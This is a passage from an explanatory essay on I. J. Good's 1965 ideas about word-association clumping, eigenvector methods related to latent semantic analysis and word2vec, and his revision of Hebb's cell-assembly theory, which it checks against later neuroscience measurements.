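| fare | 1 (1.5) | 0 (–0.5) | 0 (–0.5) | 0 (–0.5) |
| ferry | 0 (–1) | 5 (3) | 0 (–1) | 0 (–1) |
| passenger | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (–1) | 0 (–1) |
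| flour | 0 (–1.5) | 0 (–1.5) | 5 (2.5) | 1 (0.5) |
| oven | 0 (–1.5) | 0 (–1.5) | 1 (0.5) | 5 (2.5) |

"Ferry" never appears with "fare" or "bus", but it shares the word "passenger" with them. Suppose the first guess is poor and gives +1 to "bus", "fare", "ferry" and "flour" and –1 to "passenger" and "oven". The documents then score 1, 1, 1 and –3, so only the cake recipe is on the negative side. Scoring the words from these documents gives 1, 1, 2, 2, –1 and –5, so "passenger" joins the travel words and "flour" joins "oven". The documents then score 6, 6, –6 and –6, and nothing changes after that. The total score has risen from 6 to 12 to 24. The method has put "ferry" and "fare" in one clump, although no document contains both.

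A different start can lead to a worse result. If "ferry" begins on the same side as "flour" and "oven", with the other three words opposite, the ferry guide scores zero. Good doesn't explain what to do with a zero. If the program counts it as –1, the process stops at a total of 16, with the ferry guide grouped with the recipes. The method guarantees only a local maximum, so it makes sense to try several starts and keep the best result.

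Splitting the travel clump again separates "bus" and "fare" from "ferry". "Passenger" scores zero because it fits both sides equally well, so the clumps should ideally overlap. Good allows this by admitting every item that scores above some negative threshold. If "bus" and "fare" score 2, "passenger" 0 and "ferry" –4, a threshold of –1 gives the clump "bus, fare, passenger", and reversing the signs gives "ferry, passenger". But "ferry" and "fare" are no longer together, so the system can estimate an association between them only from the larger clump.

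The choice of k also matters more than Good suggests. With k = 1/3, going from no occurrences to one counts as much as going from one to five. With k = 0.01, the first step counts almost three times as much as the second, so a single stray word can have a large effect.

Clumps must still be turned into estimates of probability. Good refers to his monograph for methods of doing this and admits that they "have not been completely worked out". One simple possibility is to pool the counts for the words in a clump. Direct counting gives "ferry" an association factor of zero with the bus guide, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. But all 3 of the counted words in the bus guide are travel words, compared with only 9 of the 21 in the whole table. Travel words are therefore 2.3 times as common in the guide as in the whole table, and that factor could be used for "ferry".

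### A vector for every word and document

Good also describes a method that uses vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of clumps. He multiplies B by B′ to get a table comparing every pair of words, and B′ by B to get one comparing documents. An eigenvector of such a table is a vector that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is scaled. BB′ and B′B have the same eigenvalues, apart from extra zero eigenvalues for the larger table, so each eigenvector for words has a partner for documents.

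For w words, BB′ has w eigenvectors, which Good orders by eigenvalue. The vector for a word such as "ferry" consists of that word's entry in each eigenvector. The vector for a document comes from the partner eigenvectors in the same way. The relevance of a word to a document is the correlation coefficient between their vectors. The relationship between relevance and mutual information would be found by experiment, so that the system could use relevance in equation 5.1, the retrieval formula.

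The method is closely related to clumping. If steps 3 and 4 rescaled the scores each time instead of reducing them to +1 or –1, the scores would normally converge on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue. In the small table, this first eigenvector is positive for the four travel words and negative for "flour" and "oven", which gives the same division as before.

As written, though, the recipe doesn't give definite answers. Reversing every sign in an eigenvector gives another eigenvector, and Good gives no rule for matching the signs of the word and document eigenvectors. The small table has three positive eigenvalues, about 28.5, 11.5 and 4. With all three dimensions, the relevance of "ferry" to the bus guide is –0.63 when the signs match, but +0.98 when only the second word eigenvector is reversed.

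This is easy to fix by calculating each document eigenvector from its partner as B′u/√λ, where u is the word eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue. But balancing always leaves BB′ with an eigenvalue of zero, for which the formula would divide by zero, so at most w – 1 of the w pairs are properly defined. Equal eigenvalues also leave some freedom in choosing the eigenvectors.

A more serious problem is that every dimension counts equally, however small its eigenvalue. The full set of eigenvectors forms an orthogonal matrix U. Voteview's *Singular Value Decomposition*, notes from a project on voting in the US Congress, gives the identity UU′ = I for such a matrix, so the vectors of any two different words are at right angles. Judged by the angle between vectors, "ferry" is no closer to "bus" than to "oven". The vectors still carry information about which words go with which documents, but accidental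 patterns in the text influence that information as much as the main patterns do.

Multiplying each dimension by √λ restores the right weights. If the system then keeps every dimension and adds up the products of word and document entries, it reproduces B exactly, including the gaps it was supposed to fill. To estimate anything new, it has to drop the weaker dimensions. In the small table, the entry for "ferry" in the bus guide is –1. The strongest dimension alone makes it +0.9, because it groups all the travel words and both guides together. The second dimension contributes –1.9, which separates buses from ferries again.

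Good thought the eigenvector method would require an "exceedingly great" amount of calculation, but he thought a next-generation computer might manage the clumping algorithm. With 30,000 words and as many documents, one round of scoring takes 900 million multiplications, or 15 minutes at a million a second. Finding all the eigenvectors takes at least about 30,000³ operations, or ten months at the same speed. Needham, in an article based on lectures he gave in spring 1963, also saw that clumps must be related to eigenvectors. But he couldn't say how, and he thought solving the eigenvector problem for tables of that size would almost be "a research project in itself".

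### Latent semantic analysis and word vectors

Pairing the eigenvectors, with matched signs and the right weights, gives the singular value decomposition of B, though Good doesn't use that name in the 1965 paper. He credits the theorem on shared eigenvalues to J. J. Sylvester. *On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition* (Stewart, 1993) credits Sylvester and four other mathematicians with establishing that the decomposition exists and developing its theory. Good later published an article on the decomposition, *Some Applications of the Singular Decomposition of a Matrix* (1969), in the statistics journal *Technometrics*.

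In 1990 Scott Deerwester and colleagues used singular value decomposition to retrieve documents, a method they called latent semantic analysis. They applied it to a table of words and documents and kept only about 100 of the strongest dimensions. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this gives the closest possible approximation to the table for that number of dimensions, measured by squared error. A document could then match a request without containing any of its words.

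Word vectors became popular in 2013 with word2vec, a Google program that learned them by predicting which words occur near each other. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of word2vec implicitly factorises a table of mutual information, in the same pointwise sense that Good used. With enough dimensions, the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbouring word's vector would equal the pair's mutual information minus a constant. People normally use only a few hundred dimensions, so the product approximates this value, and the approximation gives more weight to frequent pairs.

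| | Good's eigenvector method | Latent semantic analysis | Word2vec, as Levy and Goldberg explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Words by documents | Words by documents | Words by neighbouring words |
| Cell | Balanced log(f + k) | Frequency, often reweighted in later versions | Mutual information minus a constant |
| Dimensions | All | About 100 | A few hundred |
| Weight of each dimension | Equal | Proportional to √λ | Learned as part of the vectors |

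Good's table is closely related to the one Levy and Goldberg described. The mutual information between a word and a document is the logarithm of their joint frequency, minus a term for the word and a term for the document, plus a constant. Balancing removes anything that depends only on the row or only on the column, so balancing a table of mutual information gives Good's B, apart from the small constant k. The later methods work because they keep only the strongest dimensions, a step Good's method lacks.

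These similarities aren't evidence that Good influenced the later work. Deerwester and colleagues presented their method as a form of factor analysis, which psychologists had long used to reduce large tables to a few dimensions, and the Eckart–Young theorem dates from 1936. Levy and Goldberg were explaining a program whose designers hadn't set out to factorise a table. The Cambridge unit's influence on Good is much better documented, because he cites its members and compares his algorithm with Needham's.

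Current language models don't build such a table either. They start with a learned vector for each word or piece of a word, and their layers then adjust it to the context, so "fare" gets different vectors in a sentence about ferries and in one about food. To predict the next word, a model compares a vector for the whole context with one for each item in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Every word gets some probability, even if it never followed that context in the training text. Many document search systems use separate models, trained on example pairs to give a request and a suitable passage similar vectors.

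## Cell assemblies and subassemblies as a theory of thought

Good's account of recall requires the brain to store associations among words. He considered giving each word its own neuron. A vocabulary of 30,000 words would then need a built-in fibre from every word to every other, about 900 million fibres, nearly all of them idle at any moment. He preferred to spread each word over a great many neurons and use each neuron for many words, much as superimposed coding uses each hole in a card for several index terms. Donald Hebb's cell assemblies already worked this way, and Good spent the longest section of the paper revising them.

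### Hebb's assemblies

Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, started from the puzzle of how people can score well on IQ tests after losing large parts of the brain. One man had an IQ of 160 or higher after surgeons removed a prefrontal lobe, and a woman scored 115 after losing the entire right half of her cortex, the brain's outer layer. Hebb suggested that a concept, once learned, can survive damage that would have prevented the person from learning it. This makes sense if many neurons hold the concept and no single one is essential.

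Hebb also wanted to explain how a thought can outlast the stimulus that set it off. Activity in a short loop of neurons dies out within about a hundredth of a second, because it gets back to neurons that are still recovering from their last pulse. Hebb replaced the loop with an irregular three-dimensional lattice, in which activity can take another path when one is blocked. He thought it might then last for half a second or a second. He chose this duration to match roughly how long attention stays on one thing, so the match in duration between assemblies and thoughts is not evidence for the theory.

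An assembly grows slowly, as repeated stimulation strengthens its connections. Some neurons stop firing in time with the rest and drop out, which Hebb called fractionation, while others join. Once established, an assembly can activate another, usually with some help from the senses. In Hebb's theory, a train of thought is a series of assemblies, which he called a "phase sequence".

### Full on or full off

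Hebb's student Peter Milner found a serious fault in this scheme. Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, compared Hebb's network to a nuclear reactor, which runs steadily if each fission causes one more on average. In a reactor, a rise in activity slightly lowers that average, so the reactor corrects itself. In Hebb's network, a rise in activity increases the average, because a neuron fires more easily when many pulses reach it at once. If the average neuron fires 1.001 others, activity grows, which raises the average further, until every neuron is firing as fast as it can. If the average falls slightly below 1, activity dies out. The network therefore has only two stable states, "full on" and "full off". As Good puts the objection, there could ultimately be only one assembly, filling the whole cortex.

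Hebb had left out inhibition, which many physiologists doubted when he was developing the theory. By 1957 John Eccles and others had won acceptance for it, and Milner included it in his revision, subtitled "Mark II". In Milner's version, each long-axon neuron excites distant neurons and also some short-axon neurons nearby, which inhibit its neighbours. Suppose a neuron could fire ten others if nothing inhibited them. Activity spreads until inhibition blocks nine pulses out of ten, and each neuron then fires one other on average. Any further rise in activity brings more inhibition, and activity falls back.

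Milner also assumed that local inhibitory neurons mostly do not inhibit the neuron that excites them, which keeps activity within one group. As the group's neurons fatigue, they inhibit their surroundings less. Outside neurons then start to fire and inhibit the fatigued ones, and another group becomes active.

Good's other addition was priming. A pulse that reaches a neuron without firing it leaves the neuron easier to fire for many seconds. This explains how one assembly can lead to another without merging with it. Suppose a child often hears thunder after seeing lightning. The "lightning" assembly primes various neurons, and some of them then fire along with the "thunder" assembly. After enough storms, these neurons become part of "thunder". The next time "lightning" fires and then fatigues, they are primed and can set off the rest of "thunder".

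A computer test of these ideas was published before Milner's paper. Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956), in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, simulated networks of neurons on an IBM 704. They started with an unorganised network, and assemblies formed in it. The simulation also produced growth, fractionation and a plausible mechanism for short-term memory. But the assemblies did "not yet act just as the theory requires", and Rochester and colleagues hoped to do better by changing both the theory and the program. Their result is good evidence that simple learning rules can organise a network into groups, but it left open whether such groups could follow one another like thoughts.

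### Good's "Mark III"

The first of Good's two changes was the subassembly, a smaller group of more densely connected neurons within an assembly. When the assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active, and these may break up into even smaller and longer-lasting groups. Good expected density to vary from place to place in any large, partly random network, and he thought the dense parts would reverberate longest. He answered the objection that these parts would tire sooner because they are busier by saying that their synapses would be stronger, but stronger synapses could also make the neurons fire faster and tire sooner.

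Good's second change was to have a central region, Penfield's centrencephalic system, regulate activity in the cortex. In Milner's theory, inhibition is local, so active neurons can't be too close together. Good pictured one of Milner's assemblies as a three-dimensional fishing net that fills the cortex, with inhibited neurons in the holes, and he thought this shape left too little room for variety. In his version, the central region excites the cortex when it is quiet. As activity rises, the region sends more and more inhibitory pulses to the parts that are still inactive. Assemblies can then have almost any shape, though they all end up about the same size. The same mechanism would control how awake a person is.

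This makes a large repertoire of assemblies more plausible, but Good admitted that somebody still had to prove mathematically that enough distinct ones could exist. He also relied on a brain region that was partly hypothetical.

### One cycle of thought

In Good's version, a single step of thought goes roughly like this:

1. No assembly is firing. The centrencephalic system stimulates the cortex, and the subassemblies that are already active become more active.
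2. Activity reaches a critical level. The active neurons, including those in the centrencephalic system, inhibit most of the others, and one assembly dominates the cortex.
3. The assembly fires for about half a second. This is the conscious thought, perhaps a word or a familiar phrase.
4. The assembly tires and breaks up. Some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds.
5. These subassemblies, those left by earlier assemblies and any new input from the senses help to select the next assembly.

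A sentence that takes ten seconds to say would involve about twenty assemblies, and its first word can still affect the choice of the last. Good suggests that active subassemblies correspond to unconscious and especially "preconscious" thoughts. Subassemblies also connect the theory with his account of communication, because they can be active to different degrees and so can carry probabilities forward after the assembly has stopped firing. The brain learns something new when the winning combination of subassemblies is new. These subassemblies then strengthen their connections with one another, and the combination becomes a permanent assembly.

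Two assemblies are associated through the subassemblies they share. If B and C have just fired, the force they exert on a third assembly A is

|A·B| + |A·C| − |A·B·C|,

where |A·B| is the current strength of the subassemblies that A and B share, and |A·B·C| is the strength of those common to all three. Suppose "lava" leaves active subassemblies of strength 8 that also belong to "volcano", and "geology" leaves some of strength 5. If subassemblies of strength 3 are common to all three, the total is 10. Good subtracts the 3 to avoid counting it twice, just as the retrieval formula corrects for overlapping index terms. A brain would make this correction without any arithmetic, because each subassembly is physically there only once. However, two clues can never be worth more together than separately under this formula, and in document retrieval they sometimes are.

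### Reciting pi

Good illustrates the cycle with people who can recite several hundred digits of pi, such as the mathematician A. C. Aitken and the songwriter Tom Lehrer. Suppose Aitken has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The current digit alone can't determine the next one, since 5 is followed by 9, then by 3 and then by 8 within the first eleven decimal places. But if no sequence of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, any six consecutive digits determine the next one. For example, 5 follows 415926.

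Good doesn't explain why he chose six digits. In 500 random digits, the chance that some five-digit sequence occurs twice is about 70 per cent. For six-digit sequences it is only about 12 per cent, so six is the shortest length at which the sequences would probably all be different.

The brain must record which digits came before and in what order. Good assumes that each digit's subassemblies die out one after another. If each digit starts with six and loses one each time Aitken moves on to a new digit, then just before the 5 is due, the 6 still has all six, the 2 has five, the 9 has four, the earlier 5 has three, the 1 has two and the 4 has one. If the 4 and the 1 had come in the opposite order, their counts would be swapped. Aitken has learned to follow the original pattern with a 5.

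Good overlooks a difficulty with repeated digits. When a digit's assembly fires again, all its subassemblies start afresh, which erases the trace of the earlier occurrence. The sequences 535 and 335 both leave a fresh 5 and a slightly older 3, so nothing distinguishes them. About 85 per cent of random six-digit sequences contain a repeat. Some of the lost information might not matter, and a longer stretch of preceding digits would help. Good mentions that a calculating prodigy probably has a separate assembly for each of the hundred pairs of digits. This largely solves the problem, because six random digits treated as three pairs include a repeated pair only 3 per cent of the time.

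Good bases his clearest experiment on this example, proposing it as a way to measure how many subassemblies there are and how long they last. If Aitken slows down enough, the oldest subassemblies should die too early, and he should get stuck. At half a second per digit, six digits take three seconds. If no subassembly lasts longer than ten seconds, he should fail when he takes more than about 1.7 seconds per digit, provided he doesn't repeat digits silently in between. But success at a slower speed wouldn't refute the theory, because Good allows some subassemblies to last for several minutes.

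The theory also explains why people recite sequences forwards. The subassemblies left by a sequence are the ones that were active just before its next member fired, so they tend to fire that member again. This requires more than two assemblies, because the subassemblies shared by a single pair don't record which came first. Although Good doesn't say so, isolated pairs should therefore be about as easy to recall backwards as forwards, unlike long sequences. This prediction is a better test, because it depends less on how long subassemblies last.

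### Why synapses change in rare, random steps

Assemblies last a lifetime only if the synapses that hold them together are stable. Rosenblatt had pointed out that if learning permanently lowered neurons' firing thresholds, the thresholds would all tend to end up at the minimum. In Good's version of Hebb's rule, synaptic strengths step up or down at random, in what he called mutations, and this keeps them from all ending up at the maximum in a similar way.

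The steps must also be rare. If a synapse could have any strength from 0 to 10 and every use raised it by one step, ten uses would take it to the maximum.

If each use has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a synapse's strength, and a million synapses take part in the firing of an assembly, about 1,000 of them move up a step each time, give or take about 30. The assembly as a whole therefore grows stronger at a steady rate, even though each change is a matter of chance. Downward steps must be rare too, or a memory would vanish during a few months of disuse.

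Good also made the chances depend on a synapse's current strength. A stronger synapse is less likely to move up when used and more likely to move down when idle. For example, a synapse of strength s might have (10 − s) chances in 10,000 of moving up in an interval when it is used, and s chances in 10,000 of moving down in an idle one. Its strength then settles around 5 if it is used half the time, and around 9, still short of the maximum, if it is used nine-tenths of the time.

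If synapses rarely move up a step, it is harder to explain how people remember something that happened only once. In his 1959 lecture, Good suggested that activity might go round its circuits 100 or 200 times during a single thought. With a 1 in 1,000 chance on each of 200 rounds, a synapse has an 18 per cent chance of moving up, which could be enough for a lasting trace.

The rule also implies that even when someone recalls an old event often, some synapses step downwards and the weaker subassemblies become detached. The memory, including any embellishments added since the event, gets simpler and more stereotyped. Good thinks that frequent recall still preserves more detail than no recall. Psychologists could test both claims by comparing people's later accounts with the first one, but many theories of forgetting would predict the same results.

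### Five levels of memory

Good compares human memory to a computer's, which has a small, fast store backed by larger, slower ones. He proposes five levels and calls the classification conjectural.

| Level | Time span | Physical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recall | About half a second | The assembly that is firing |
| Attention span | Half a second to 10 seconds, perhaps several minutes | Active subassemblies |
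| Short-term | From 10 seconds or 10 minutes to a day | Primed neurons |
| Medium-term | A day to a month, or to a week above the age of 50 | Synaptic strengths, with little loss |
| Long-term | A month to a hundred years | Synaptic strengths, with detail lost |

The last two levels have the same mechanism and differ only in how much has faded. The short-term level is the least convincing, because Milner needed priming to last for seconds or perhaps minutes, and Good extends it to a day without evidence. It is also unclear why Good needs this level. Hebb needed a temporary store because synapses take time to grow and something must hold the memory in the meantime. Good's synapses can step up in strength as soon as they are used, so they should already hold the memory of this morning's breakfast.

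The table implies an experiment. Stopping all firing in the cortex for a minute should erase the first two levels and leave the others largely intact.

### Abstractions, dreams and sleep

Good uses subassemblies to explain how a brain forms general concepts. When the "bus" assembly fires, it slightly activates closely associated assemblies, such as "ferry" and "train", which in turn slightly activate their own associates. Soon a clump of assemblies is slightly active, though at most one of them will fire next. Their shared activity makes a new assembly more likely to form to represent the clump, especially if the language has a word for it, such as "vehicle". The build-up is unconscious, so the new idea seems to arrive in a flash of inspiration.

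The faint activity explains where the material for a new concept comes from, but Good doesn't explain why the brain forms a separate "vehicle" assembly instead of merging "bus" and "ferry" into one. He recognises the gap and calls ensuring that this mechanism works one of the most vital problems in designing the machine.

Similar processes would build up a child's language. Assemblies for simple speech sounds come first, because the child enjoys matching sounds it has heard. Assemblies for syllables and words follow, and they share subassemblies with those sounds and with experiences such as the taste of milk. Good adds that farm animals might influence the speech sounds of agricultural communities, which is one of his more testable suggestions but not one of the more plausible.

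According to Good, the cortex has too little energy during a dream to sustain many full assemblies, so the assemblies inhibit subassemblies less. More subassemblies are active than in waking life, in less logical combinations. This is supposed to explain the rapid imagery and non sequiturs of dreams. Dreams are easy to forget because their activity is weak and waking activity soon erases it. A sleepy person repeats thoughts because a tired assembly can recover and fire again before other activity has dispersed its subassemblies.

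Most of Good's account of dreams only restates familiar facts in the theory's terms. He doesn't derive how much weaker the activity should be or how many more subassemblies should be active. He could also have explained slow, orderly dreams, by saying that the cortex had too little energy for anything else.

Good also suggests that sleep gives the brain time to consolidate the day's experiences by sorting them into clumps, which would improve its judgements of probability. An ultraintelligent machine might need periods of rest for the same reason, "but not by being switched off". If he is right, people should be better at seeing connections between things they have never encountered together, such as "ferry" and "fare", after sleep than after the same time awake.

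The sorting Good proposes for sleep fits badly with his account of dreams. If subassemblies combine illogically in dreams and the learning rule strengthens whatever fires together, sleep should also reinforce those illogical combinations. Good could have confined the sorting to dreamless sleep or made learning weaker during dreams, but he doesn't discuss the problem.

### Allport's objection

The psychologist Floyd Allport had objected that Hebb's theory makes the wrong prediction about wholes and parts. Suppose a person learns to see a triangle by looking at its three corners. The assemblies for the corners, a, b and c, together give rise to an assembly t for the whole triangle. Allport saw no reason why the person shouldn't then see the corners and an equally vivid triangle at the same time, but people actually see either the separate parts or the whole.

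Good replies that t contains only part of each of a, b and c, along with neurons that belong to none of them. So when t fires, the assemblies for the corners are only partly active, and the person isn't conscious of them as separate things.

This is a fair answer, but it works only because Good also assumes that a dominant assembly inhibits the rest of the cortex. Without that assumption, a, b and c could fire in full alongside t, even though t includes only pieces of them. Good needs some inhibition anyway, because without it activity would fill the cortex. But he further assumes that inhibition is strong enough to allow only one assembly at a time, partly because people seem to have one conscious thought at a time.

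### Other possible tests

Good's explanation of brain rhythms comes closer to a real prediction. In dreamless sleep, the cortex receives little input except from the centrencephalic system. Feedback between the two should make activity rise and fall about once every half-second, the normal duration of an assembly. Good identifies this cycle with the delta rhythm, the slow waves recorded during sleep. The match gives the theory some support because Hebb had taken the half-second figure from studies of attention, not brain waves.

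Good gives the alpha rhythm, which appears when the eyes are closed, a frequency of about five cycles a second. He infers that visual assemblies last only a fifth of a second, since they occupy a smaller region. But the alpha rhythm is normally about 8 to 13 cycles a second, so by his reasoning they would have to last about a tenth of a second. He could easily have changed the figure again, because he had no independent estimate of how long visual assemblies last.

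Good also conjectures that people's errors in judging how long ago something happened are roughly proportional to the time elapsed. Someone who can barely tell nine days from ten should also barely be able to tell nine years from ten, if other memories don't help to fix the date. This is easy to test, but the result would provide little evidence about subassemblies, because Good bases the conjecture on introspection and memories could fade in this way whatever they consisted of.

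Subassemblies are difficult to test because Good admits that Milner's primed neurons might account for everything subassemblies were meant to explain. But a subassembly keeps firing after the assembly breaks up, whereas a primed neuron can be silent and is only easier to fire, so recordings from enough individual neurons could in principle show which happens during the ten seconds after a thought. However, Good expected both mechanisms to exist and warned against "Ockham's lobotomy", meaning too much eagerness to reduce a theory of the brain to one mechanism. He may well have been right about the brain, but finding either mechanism would then have counted in his favour. Huyck and Passmore, in a later review, report growing support for Hebb's assemblies, but this is evidence for the idea Good started from and not necessarily for what he added to it.

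## Good's quantitative model of the brain and later evidence

Good described assemblies mostly in words, but he also gave a few numbers and proposed a formula for the strength of the connection between two assemblies. He meant these as examples of how a quantitative theory might begin. Each rests on a short calculation that is easy to repeat and to compare with neuroscientists' later measurements.

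### A thirtieth of the cortex

Good estimated the size of an assembly from superimposed coding, the punched-card method he had compared with the brain in 1959. Suppose a card has N places for holes, each index term has its own random set of v places, and m terms describe each document. A given place then stays unpunched with probability (1 – v/N)^m. Good wanted this to be one half, because more patterns have half their places punched than any other number. On a card with ten places, 252 patterns have five holes and only 45 have two. Setting the probability to one half gives

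v/N = 1 – 2^(–1/m).

In the 1965 paper, Good chose m = 20 because he considered "twenty questions" a reasonably fair game. The formula gives 0.034, and he concluded that a word takes up about a thirtieth of the cortex. He put the cortex at five billion neurons, so each word would have about 170 million of them.

Good called this not much better than a guess, and the answer depends largely on the choice of m. Ten terms would give a fifteenth of the cortex and 100 terms about 1/145. His only physiological support was that Penfield's experiments didn't contradict the estimate. Penfield had found that electrically stimulating a small area of cortex could stop a patient from recalling part of his vocabulary.

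It is also doubtful that a brain would benefit from having half its places in use. Space on a card is scarce. With 300 places and ten holes per term, twenty terms fill about half the card, and a term that isn't on it will match by chance about once in 1,200 tries. With 170 million neurons per word, chance matches practically never happen, so the brain could use much smaller assemblies.

Energy sets a tighter limit. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Peter Lennie compared the energy the human cortex uses with the energy needed for a single pulse. He estimated that the average neuron has enough energy for only about 0.16 pulses a second, and that perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of neurons can be strongly active at once. Good counted a neuron as part of an active assembly if it fired at least once in about half a second. On that definition, Lennie's estimate allows an assembly to fill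 up to 8 per cent of the cortex, or Good's figure of a thirtieth if each neuron fires only two or three times. But in 1959 Good had imagined 100 or 200 circuits per thought, and if each neuron fired 100 times, an assembly could fill less than a thousandth of the cortex.

Recordings from people with epilepsy also suggest smaller assemblies. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and some neurons there respond to a particular person or building across very different pictures. Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated that such a neuron responds to well under 1 per cent of the things a person might recognise. A single concept would then activate a similarly small share of the neurons in that region.

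### How many assemblies can share neurons

In Good's theory, associations depend on the neurons that assemblies have in common. Two unrelated assemblies that each fill a random thirtieth of the cortex share 1/900 of it, and q of them share 1/30^q. With five billion neurons, the numbers fall quickly:

| Assemblies | Neurons common to all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 million |
| 3 | 185,000 |
| 4 | 6,200 |
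| 5 | 200 |
| 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.2 |

The common part shrinks to a single neuron when q = log₃₀(5 × 10⁹), or about 6.6. Good inferred that the brain can represent interactions, the corrections for overlapping clues, only up to about the sixth or seventh order. (His appendix defines an interaction among six events as fifth-order, so he was using the term loosely here.) He didn't think the limit was a serious handicap, because statisticians who analyse experiments with many factors can usually ignore high-order interactions.

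The limit hardly depends on the number of neurons. Good (1962) had estimated that the cortex has ten billion neurons, which would give a limit of 6.8. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) counted cell nuclei in dissolved brain tissue and found about 16 billion neurons, which gives 6.9. The limit depends much more on the size of the assemblies. If each fills 1 per cent of the cortex, the limit falls to 5.1, and at 0.1 per cent it is 3.4.

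Good's limit is also generous, because seven neurons scattered over the cortex are unlikely to keep one another firing. If a subassembly needs at least 1,000 neurons, at most four assemblies can share one, even with Good's own figures. But the calculation applies only to assemblies with no previous association. Learning could enlarge the part they share, so the limit is less strict for familiar combinations.

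### The inhibition bound

Good's most elaborate estimate concerns inhibitory synapses. He assumed that any two neurons are equally likely to be connected, that each neuron has m inhibitory synapses and vastly more excitatory ones, and that one inhibitory pulse outweighs any number of excitatory pulses arriving at about the same time. Let b be the proportion of the cortex that is active. A neuron avoids inhibition only if all m of the neurons that could inhibit it are silent, which has probability (1 – b)^m. Since active neurons must also escape inhibition by the centrencephalic system, b has to be smaller than this:

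b < (1 – b)^m, and therefore m < log b / log(1 – b).

Good took b to be 1/15, enough for one assembly and an equal amount of activity in other subassemblies. The formula then gives

m < 2.708 / 0.0690 ≈ 39.

The online transcription of the paper has 52 instead of 39. A value of 52 would require b to be about 1/18, so it is either a copying error or an arithmetic error in the original.

The formula conflicts with the punched-card argument, which implies that half the cortex is active. For that to be true, each neuron would need fewer than one inhibitory synapse. Good could use the cards to estimate the size of an assembly only by ignoring this implication about total activity.

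Good doubted that any biochemical mechanism could produce the right m without feedback while the brain was growing. But he noticed that the cortex has about 2³² neurons, and conjectured that each neuron might acquire one inhibitory synapse every time the cells divide, 31 in all. In the 1959 lecture he had used the same power of two to explain the number of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, so the coincidence isn't much evidence for either explanation.

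The measured numbers of inhibitory synapses are far higher. *Numbers of synapses* (2005), a note on figures from a textbook, gives about 6,000 synapses per neuron in the visual cortex of cats, of which 16 per cent, or about 960, are inhibitory. *Neuron Cascade and Indeterminacy* gives 10,000 inputs for a typical cortical neuron, of which 30 per cent, or 3,000, are inhibitory. Run backwards with 960 inhibitory synapses per neuron, Good's formula allows at most 0.54 per cent of the cortex to be active, which is close to Lennie's figure for strong activity.

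The agreement is probably luck, because inhibition doesn't work as Good assumed. His rule was a common simplification. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised the standard mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and McCulloch recalled in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* that they too had treated inhibition as absolute "for simplicity". In real neurons, excitation and inhibition offset each other. In 1998 Shadlen and Newsome analysed a model in which a cortical neuron receives hundreds of excitatory pulses between successive pulses of its own. They found that it could respond in a graded way only if inhibition balanced the excitation. Such a neuron can receive many inhibitory pulses and still fire, so the number of its inhibitory synapses doesn't set a limit on how much of the cortex can be active.

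### Connections as causes

Good wanted the strength of a connection to represent a definite quantity. Let F be the firing of one or more assemblies and E the firing of the assembly that might come next. He first suggested using the retrieval formula. Connections would represent the mutual information I(E : F), and the centrencephalic system would supply the remaining term, log P(E).

Log P(E) poses a difficulty because it is negative. For an assembly that follows only one thought in a million, the natural logarithm of P(E) is –13.8. The central region would have to add a large constant for every assembly to turn such numbers into positive forces. Good objected that the calculation would be "ill-conditioned", meaning that small errors in the large forces could change which assembly wins.

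He slightly preferred a measure from his own work on causality, the "intrinsic" tendency of F to cause E:

K(E : F) = log [P(not E) / P(not E | F)].

K measures how far F reduces the chance that E fails to fire. Suppose assembly E has a 0.1 probability of firing next, which rises to 0.4 after F. Its chance of staying silent falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so K is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.6, or 0.405. The centrencephalic system adds a force of –log[1 – P(E)], which is 0.105 here and is close to P(E) when P(E) is small. The two terms add up to –log[1 – P(E | F)], which increases with the probability of E given F.

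Without the central force, the wrong assembly could win. The table compares this assembly with a rival that is more probable but depends less on F.

| | P(E) | P(E \| F) | K(E : F) | Central force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assembly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.105 | 0.511 |
| Rival | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.241 | 0.357 | 0.598 |

The first assembly has the stronger connection, but the rival has the larger total and fires. If no assembly's total reaches some threshold, Good expects a new assembly to form or the next thought to be a non sequitur.

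Good could have left out the central region if connections represented –log[1 – P(E | F)] directly. But then F would have a positive connection even to assemblies whose probability it didn't change, and the strengths of independent causes would no longer add up, as K values do. Good's example of independent causes is a firing squad in which two marksmen shoot independently once they have the order. Suppose a second clue, G, would by itself raise the first assembly's probability of firing from 0.1 to 0.25. F divides the chance that the assembly stays silent by 1.5 and G divides it by 1.2, so together they reduce it from 0.9 to 0.5. Adding mutual information instead would multiply the probability of firing by 4 and then by 2.5, making the assembly certain to fire.

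Adding K values never gives a probability above 1, however strong the clues, but it can give an assembly a negative probability when several clues count against it.

K is less suitable for recalling something like an actor's name from several weak clues. Suppose the name has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of five clues, taken alone, triples it. Adding the clues' mutual information raises the name's probability to 24 per cent. Adding their K values raises it to only 1.1 per cent, because for improbable events K is roughly the difference between two probabilities, and here those differences are small. Good allows for interaction terms to correct the sum, but here they would have to supply nearly all of the total.

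Later modellers had more success with the suggestion he liked less. Anders Lansner and Örjan Ekeberg (1989), in *A One-Layer Feedback Artificial Neural Network with a Bayesian Learning Rule*, built a memory network in which the connection between units i and j has the weight

log [P(i and j) / (P(i) × P(j))],

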